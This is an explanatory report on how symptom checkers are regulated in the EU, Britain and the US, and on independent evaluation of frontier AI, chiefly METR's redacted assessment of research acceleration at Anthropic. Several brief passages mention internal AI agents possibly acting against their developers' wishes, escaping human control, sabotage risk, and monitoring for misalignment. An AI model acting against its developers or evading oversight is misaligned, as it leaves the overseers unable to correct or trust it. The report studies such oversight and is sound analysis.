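Medical device regulators can take a dangerous product off the market, which no outside tester can do. Between 2015 and 2026, the European Union tightened its rules for symptom checkers, Great Britain mostly kept its old ones, and the United States continued to exempt the products from review. There is little evidence that the outside audits caused any of this. Their best-documented effect on a regulator is a letter that two British officials sent in December 2020 to David Watkins, the doctor who had spent years testing Babylon's chatbot.

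### The lowest risk class

Under European law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Until 2021 the rules came from a 1993 directive, which Britain wrote into its own regulations in 2002. The directive divided devices into four classes, from lowest to highest risk (I, IIa, IIb and III).

The drafters were thinking mainly of equipment. A diagnostic device went into a higher class if, for instance, it sent energy into the body or directly monitored a vital function. Other powered devices fell into Class I by default, and the law treated software as a powered device. A symptom checker only processes typed answers, so it was usually placed in Class I, which also included wheelchairs.

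The maker of a Class I device compiled its own technical file, declared that the product met the legal requirements, and registered it with the national regulator, which in Britain was the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For a higher class, the maker would have needed a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government authorises to inspect devices and their manufacturers.

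MedCity News reported in 2020 that Babylon's chatbot was a Class I medical device. The MHRA kept a register of Class I devices, but Watkins explains to Lomas (2021), in *UK's MHRA says it has 'concerns' about Babylon Health*, that the law did not require the agency to assess them or companies to submit their development documents. A patient could therefore learn from the register who made a symptom checker, but not whether anyone outside the company had checked its advice.

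### Rule 11 and the products it left alone

The European Union replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in April 2017 and applied from 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The regulation's Rule 11 sorts software by the harm that a decision based on its output could do:

| Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Class |
|---|---|
| A decision could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
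| A decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Any other such decision | IIa |

Software that does not inform such decisions stays in Class I, apart from programs that monitor the body.

Taken literally, this would put many symptom checkers in Class III, along with artificial heart valves, because a missed heart attack can kill. In its 2019 guidance, the EU's coordinating group of regulators was less strict and also considered how far the software determines the decision. Under that guidance, a program that helps with triage but leaves the decision to a person would normally be in Class IIa or IIb.

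Either way, the company needs a notified body to examine its quality controls and clinical evidence. But the regulation has no minimum score for triage and no common set of test cases.

Rule 11 applied immediately only to new products. A company that had declared its symptom checker a Class I device before 26 May 2021 could keep selling it without a certificate until May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended this deadline to the end of 2028 because the notified bodies could not get through the work in time. To qualify, a company had to apply for certification by May 2024 and could not significantly change the product's design or purpose.

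A symptom checker that no notified body has certified may therefore still be legally on sale in Europe in late 2026. Under the condition about changes, a company can correct a bug, but it will probably lose the extension if it replaces an old question tree with a better system.

The audits probably did not cause Rule 11. The European Commission proposed the new regulation in 2012, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The EU adopted the final text 14 months before Babylon's exam claim and 19 months before the *Lancet* letter. The 2015 audit appeared during the negotiations, but in 2014 an international forum of device regulators had already published a similar scheme, which graded software by the seriousness of the illness and the weight of the software's advice.

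The rule may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications that would also alter how the regulation classifies software.

### The letter to David Watkins

Great Britain never applied the new regulation, because it left the EU before the regulation took effect. The MHRA was therefore still using the 1993 classes when it answered Watkins.

Watkins first complained to British regulators in February 2017 about what he saw as a lack of proper clinical testing. According to Lomas, Watkins says the MHRA alerted Babylon in May 2018 to two incidents in which the chatbot had missed symptoms of a heart attack and of a clot in a deep vein. He met the agency by video in September 2020 (some reports say October, when he wrote up the meeting). He also gave it a document listing 14 areas of concern.

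The regulator's reply is dated 4 December 2020. Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'* (2021) attributes it to Duncan McPherson, the agency's clinical director for devices, and Johan Ordish, its head of software-related device technologies. Carding (2021) first reported it in the *Health Service Journal* on 4 March, and Lomas followed in TechCrunch the next day. Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021) quotes the reply's central sentence: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share."

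That sentence covers several different complaints. Watkins had objected to the chatbot's triage of heart symptoms and to Babylon's advertising, terms and conditions, confidentiality agreements with staff and public attack on him. MedCity News' *Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice* (2021) reports that he had also raised a data breach in which an app user could see other patients' video consultations. In the passages reporters quoted, the officials did not address these complaints individually. The letter is therefore good evidence that the regulator took Watkins seriously, which Babylon had publicly refused to do, but weak evidence that the officials had confirmed any particular fault.

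McPherson wrote that several of the issues "fall outside of our existing remit". According to Lomas, McPherson also acknowledged in the letter that the British rules for medical software did not properly cover products such as Babylon's chatbot.

The chatbot was already a medical device, so Lintern can't be quite right in reporting that the abandoned European powers would have made such software one. Britain instead lost the higher risk class and its requirement that someone outside the company check the product before sale.

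The agency was also bound by confidentiality. McPherson told Watkins that this prevented him from saying more about any investigation, and the MHRA gave MedCity News the same reason for not revealing whether it had contacted Babylon. Babylon said it had never received notice of any regulatory action. The public could not tell whether the agency had investigated and found nothing, privately pressed Babylon for changes, or dropped the matter. People learned of the regulator's concerns only because Watkins released the letter.

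### What changed at Babylon

Watkins believed that the MHRA had been privately pressing Babylon to make changes. He told Lomas that the company's terms and conditions no longer said the chatbot was not a medical device, and that the chatbot now emphasized triage more than diagnosis. Babylon had also removed some of its promotional material about the 2018 exam event. These changes are consistent with his theory, but Babylon might have made any of them for its own reasons.

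The clearest case of an official body making Babylon back down involved an advertising claim. Babylon stopped calling its service 100% safe after an intervention by the Advertising Standards Authority, which oversees British advertising and is not a medical regulator.

Watkins was unimpressed by the changes to the chatbot itself. He said that when he posted a failure on Twitter, Babylon would fix it for a patient of that age with those symptoms but not fix the underlying problem. At other times, he said, Babylon made the chatbot send everyone with chest pain to hospital. If he was right, retesting the cases he had published would have made the product look safer than it was.

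The NHS included the chatbot among the first products in its library of recommended apps in 2017 and later removed it. Lintern reports that the NHS did so because it had decided not to support paid-for tools, so the removal was not a regulatory response to the chatbot's handling of chest pain.

### Great Britain since the letter

McPherson also told Watkins that some of the issues he had raised "may be important as we develop a new regulatory framework". This is the closest thing to a documented link between an outside test of a symptom checker and new rules. It shows that senior officials had his complaints in mind. But the MHRA needed a new framework after Brexit anyway, and its rules might have been the same without him.

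The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a public consultation on new device rules in 2021. In June 2022 the government said it would classify software in line with a 2014 international scheme, which would move many products out of Class I, the lowest-risk class. It tightened the monitoring rules first. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect safety information about products on sale and to report serious incidents quickly.

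These duties address one of Watkins's complaints, that Babylon did too little to find out what happened to patients after triage. But they apply to every kind of medical device, and there is no sign that he prompted them. Harm that nobody connects to the app will not appear in incident reports.

At the end of 2025, five years after the letter, the old classes were still in force, and a company could generally still put a new symptom checker on the market in Great Britain on its own declaration. EU device rules mostly apply in Northern Ireland, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025), so the same new app might need a notified body's certificate there.

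### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had settled its approach before the first large audit. Its 2013 guidance on mobile apps listed types of software that might legally be medical devices but that the agency would not regulate for the time being because they posed a lower risk, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

The FDA's current list includes programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and give "advice on when to consult a health care professional". The next entry covers questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. The FDA kept both entries after the 2015 audit, and together they come close to defining a symptom checker.

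In December 2016 Congress passed a law that excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, but only software for health professionals who can check the reasoning behind its recommendations. The FDA then suggested in draft guidance that it would also be lenient with some software for patients. It left this out of the final guidance in 2022, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The older exemption for symptom checkers remained.

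The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main changes helped companies that sell software to doctors. In 2022 the FDA wanted this software to offer a list of options, but it now accepts a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The 2026 guidance contains no new policy for software used by patients. According to the text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, but the FDA's existing policies, including the exemptions, still apply to it. An ordinary symptom checker in the United States is therefore legally a medical device that the FDA has chosen not to review.

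By contrast, the FDA continues to oversee software that warns a doctor of a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. It reasons that people rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion when they have no time to check it. But someone at home with chest pain is surely less able to check a questionnaire than a cardiologist is to check a risk score. The audits repeatedly found that tools missed emergencies, which is a good reason to doubt that these questionnaires are low-risk.

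Political pressure favored looser regulation. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it was too strict, and the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. If the FDA had been responding to the audits, it would have had reason to reconsider its policy on software for patients, but it left that policy unchanged.

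Covington noted in January that the FDA planned to revise its apps policy in fiscal year 2026, and that the revision might clarify which symptom checkers remain exempt. In September a lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI and software devices.

### Chatbots that disclaim diagnosis

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a day after the FDA released its revised guidance. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and the guidance contained nothing new for consumer chatbots.

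In its announcement, OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A product's intended use determines whether it is a medical device, but a disclaimer does not settle the question, because the FDA also considers advertising, statements by the company and the circumstances in which it sells the product. The agency gives the example of an app that switches on a small light. If the company sells it as a lamp, it is not a medical device, but if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients, it probably is.

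OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Health weakens the disclaimer. The company says physicians helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is very close to a definition of triage. But much of what it advertises, such as preparing questions for an appointment, is clearly not diagnosis. Even if the FDA decided that the triage advice made ChatGPT Health a device, it might still treat the product as an exempt symptom checker. The question has not come up in practice because, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's purview.

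OpenAI was more careful in Europe. At launch, it offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users with ordinary consumer accounts but excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It gave no reason in the announcement. It later confirmed to Pye that people in Britain and the EU would have to wait while it worked through additional compliance measures (*ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, 2026).

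Those measures might concern device law, privacy law or both. Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* points to Europe's strict privacy laws, which is plausible for a product that connects to medical records. Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026) discusses device law and warns that regulators will judge such a product by what it does in practice. It adds that a chatbot that counts as a medical device would also be a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. This is true only of devices that need a notified body's approval, but a triage chatbot would probably need it under Rule 11.

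The Mount Sinai audit came after the launch, so it cannot be the reason OpenAI held the product back in Europe. Withholding it gave Europeans only limited protection, because they could still describe their chest pain to ordinary ChatGPT, although they could not connect their medical records.

### The FDA's proposals of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published its most detailed ideas on the subject in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with no legal force. The agency suggests testing these products somewhat like doctors, with exams, then supervised practice, then continued checks.

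Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA might grade each function of a device by how strongly it directs the user towards an action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone cream would rank low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade.

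The company would then test whether the product's advice is too urgent or not urgent enough. It would repeat questions, reword them and hold long conversations with the product. Judges independent of both the company and the model's developer would assess the answers. The company might also use trained actors as patients. The FDA wants companies to test the finished product as users will meet it, not just the underlying model (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency also warns that developers may have trained their models on public test cases.

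The symptom checker audits ran into the same problems, but this is weak evidence that the FDA learned from the audits. The agency's work on generative AI goes back to an advisory meeting in November 2024, more than a year before ChatGPT Health existed. The works that Innolitics names as inspirations propose assessing AI the way medicine licenses clinicians. The FDA may cite audits elsewhere in the paper, but a careful committee could have thought of most of these tests without them.

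The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this because it would save those companies money and catch faults that a single early study would miss. The frequent updates to symptom checkers support the point about missed faults, but their makers' poor record of following up users is a reason for caution.

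The value of monitoring would depend on its type. One option in the paper is for independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations. That would show how often the product gives ordinary users bad advice, which neither Babylon's figures nor Watkins's could show.

The FDA has not said which chatbot functions count as medical devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. It could therefore end up setting a demanding test that ChatGPT Health never has to take. The FDA's discussion paper is also hard to reconcile with the existing exemption, which lets a questionnaire recommend a type of facility to someone with chest pain without any review because the agency considers such software lower-risk.

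The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington warns that formal guidance could be months or years away, since the FDA took years to follow a similar 2019 paper on AI devices with its main guidance.

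A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics does mention one product with a language model, from UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It talks to patients in ordinary language, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol.

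## Access, independence and consequences in frontier AI evaluation

Some outside evaluators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now have access to far more information than any outside tester of a symptom checker had. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, access to internal research data. Unlike the symptom checker testers, who could publish all their evidence, METR had to accept limits on what it could publish, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

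### What evaluators can reach

Anyone with an account can test a released model, as the Mount Sinai team did with ChatGPT Health. These tests need no permission, and other people can repeat them. But they can't cover models that a company uses only internally. This hardly mattered with symptom checkers, because patients didn't use unreleased versions, but an AI company may already be using an unreleased frontier model to write its code and help build the next model.

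Some evaluators get access to a model shortly before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's written reasoning. But it ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator that relies on the company's information can judge whether the results are consistent with each other and with past trends, but may not notice a test that the company ran badly.

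A few evaluators have worked with internal systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR says the companies let it test internal models and review private evidence about how they controlled those models.

The most detailed published example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which includes training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future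 one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment's conclusions therefore depend on the company's own records.

In October Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Much of the published detail about such access comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which may not be typical of other evaluators or companies.

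### What METR learned from the inside

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, most of which come from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

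| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Internal access improved this estimate in a way that testing public products could not. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old speed. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and he says adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

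METR could also investigate why progress had sped up. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In interviews, one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, Brinsa reports, but employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Outside testers of symptom checkers could not investigate such causes, so nobody knows whether the tools missed more emergencies in 2020 because their makers had reacted to criticism.

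### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks.

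Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis, but not most of what persuaded METR that the acceleration was about twofold. The benchmark analysis alone is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The Mount Sinai team published the prompts and results from its test of ChatGPT Health, so other people could work out that the disputed 52% figure came from two scenarios, and another team could rerun the cases on other models. If METR made a comparable mistake in its reading of the redacted evidence, no outsider could find it, and neither could some of METR's own staff. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote about the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR (2026) says it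 sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. These rules help METR get access, but they also reduce the number of people who can catch its errors.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could make the danger worse. But the same details are commercially valuable, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material posed a risk and how much was merely useful to competitors. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

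Evaluators with deep access do not always give up this much independence. In the pilot with four companies, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Sato, a METR employee, says the redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions either. But for the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

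METR's right to say that evidence was missing is still valuable. When British regulators wrote to David Watkins about Babylon's chatbot, they could not tell him more about any investigation because of confidentiality. METR could at least publish its conclusion and warn readers how much of the supporting evidence they could not see.

About six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should publish more of the evidence itself. An accountant can check a company's books privately because there are agreed rules for what the books must show. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends on judgements that other experts might dispute. The record of symptom checker audits supports her argument. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how to score a simple triage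 test, and they could make progress only because so many of the cases and results were public.

### Who pays and who chooses the questions

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This arrangement creates less conflict of interest than the company-run studies of symptom checkers. Ada, for example, paid for the study in which its own app ranked first.

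But an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR can't do this kind of work without access, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The 2015 symptom checker audit avoided this problem because it required nothing from the companies.

The prospect of a job at an AI company is another source of pressure on evaluators. One member of the METR team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which is good practice. Still, such conflicts are likely to recur because AI companies employ many of the people who can do these evaluations.

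Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

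His point about staffing is hard to dismiss. METR spent roughly half a person-year on the acceleration assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. His claim about independence looks weaker than when he made it in September. In November, the same month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR publicly contradicted the impression given by one of the company's reports. But that doesn't show METR would be equally blunt about a finding that might end its relationship with Anthropic.

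Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team meets the equity condition more clearly than the operational one, since it uses Anthropic's hardware and office space. Some operational dependence is probably unavoidable when evaluators work with confidential systems.

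An evaluator's independence depends as much on who controls the questions as on who provides the money. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result. But the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided, and METR could not require Anthropic to go ahead with the check.

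The pilot earlier in the year also let a company leave without METR announcing it. This may have helped persuade four competitors to join, but if companies that dislike their results leave quietly, the published reports will make the industry look better than it is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardising these arrangements into four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. Readers could learn from the level how much an evaluator had been able to verify, which they cannot learn from the word "independent". The levels would also make some weaknesses more obvious. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

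Cotra's objection applies to these proposals too. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it said it ran, but this offers little reassurance if nobody knows whether the tests measure the danger.

### Testers without an invitation

Evaluators in METR's position all have a company's permission. Most of the best-known symptom checker tests, including the 2015 audit and Watkins's chest pain cases, were done without permission. Typing invented symptoms into a public app carries little legal risk, but testing a frontier model often means trying to make it do something its developer forbids, which may break the terms of service. The company can close the tester's account, and in the United States a tester may also worry about laws against computer misuse and against getting around technical protections.

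Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report faults. They recommend that AI developers adopt disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. But showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice may not count as security research under that policy.

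Longpre and colleagues also want testers to use a standard report that makes a flaw easier to reproduce. Such reports, with the exact entries and the company's response, could have shortened the dispute between Babylon and Watkins over how many errors he found.

The third proposal is a system for sharing reports among everyone a flaw might affect. In the Mount Sinai asthma case, for example, other companies' models also did poorly, so a report sent only to OpenAI would have left those companies to discover the problem themselves.

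A safe harbour doesn't give testers access to anything new or oblige the company to fix what they find, and a company can withdraw a voluntary one. But it would place little burden on developers, and it would protect the people best placed to publish without anyone's approval.

### The August report and the November threshold

METR's clearest finding about Anthropic's public statements came from comparing the public and private versions of the company's report on the risks of its models. In the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

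METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would normally be trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks the company may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then, a possibility that no test of the public product could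 have revealed.

Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. She read METR's assessment, published on 5 November, as showing that the company had already crossed this threshold. Her reading is fair, but METR compared recent progress only with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had improved faster at some earlier time, the threshold would be higher than twice METR's baseline. The benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes values well below two.

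On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not agree that those models were enough to show it.

The order of events does not show that METR forced the admission. In the same week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company had its own measurements, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his. A company selling shares also has to be careful about what it tells investors, who can sue over misleading statements. But METR had been working inside the company since August, so its questions might have influenced the filing. Internal drafts might settle this, but none are public.

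METR's earlier reviews give some evidence of influence, mostly on documents. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic expected to revise the report, and METR issued an updated review. During the pilot covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and revised its report. Better reports are useful, but improving them is a much smaller change than training or releasing models differently.

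### What the law requires

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but this pledge is much weaker than a legal duty.

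The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own internal testing. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none.

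The code also asks companies to give independent evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want, but it mainly helps researchers the company has accepted.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the rules for higher-risk medical devices, the Act does not require developers to get an outside body's approval before releasing these models.

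California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly audits. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator who compares a company's public and private reports could therefore find evidence that matters in court. Anthropic's August wording seems unlikely to count as a violation, because it matched the company's best estimate and METR agreed that the risk was low. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

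No federal law requires outside evaluation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
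| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to fix the weaknesses in METR's position. If the law required a company to host evaluators, it could not drop an awkward question by withdrawing its cooperation. But government evaluators might keep even more of their evidence secret than METR did, as the British medicines regulator's silence about Babylon suggests. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report, which would at least let some people outside METR and the company read the redacted evidence.

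### Whether audits need an enforcer

The dispute over Babylon supports the view that audits change little when nobody can enforce their findings. The company attacked the doctor who tested its chatbot, but it changed its video service after an inspectorate with legal powers criticised it. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing power is a milder example, since nobody outside the company could make it continue the check.

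The best counterexample comes from face-analysis software, where companies named in a public audit greatly reduced their errors within about a year, though no regulator had ordered them to. In a more recent counterexample from frontier AI, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since extended its coverage, according to its post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

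These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim. A company may well fix a specific fault that outsiders have demonstrated, particularly if the repair is cheap and leaving the fault would be embarrassing. Neither the face-analysis companies nor OpenAI had to give up a profitable product to make these changes. An evaluator who concluded that a company should delay its best model, or slow its research while competitors carried on, would be asking it to give up much more.

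Legal power is not enough either if the authority doesn't use it. The US Food and Drug Administration could regulate many symptom checkers as medical devices but has chosen not to. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them against a company that ignores an outside evaluator.

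## What a test of a frontier model can and cannot show

An evaluator with full access to a company still has to decide what to test and how to interpret the results. Most of the difficulties in testing symptom checkers also arise with frontier models. But testers of symptom checkers could count on three things that evaluators of frontier AI can't. The software could not detect a test, doctors agreed on the right answer to many of the cases, and the products could harm patients only after their release.

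### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal. Humans can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

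The setup, or harness, is the software around a model that controls what it can use and retain. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of scores for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort:

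| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of setup made a bigger difference than the amount of reasoning. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two kinds of memory, so memory alone does not produce a high score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the role of the setup.

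OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings nearly tripled the score, and ARC Prize now publishes both figures for each model. OpenAI did not publish a comparison like this when it objected to the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health earlier that year.

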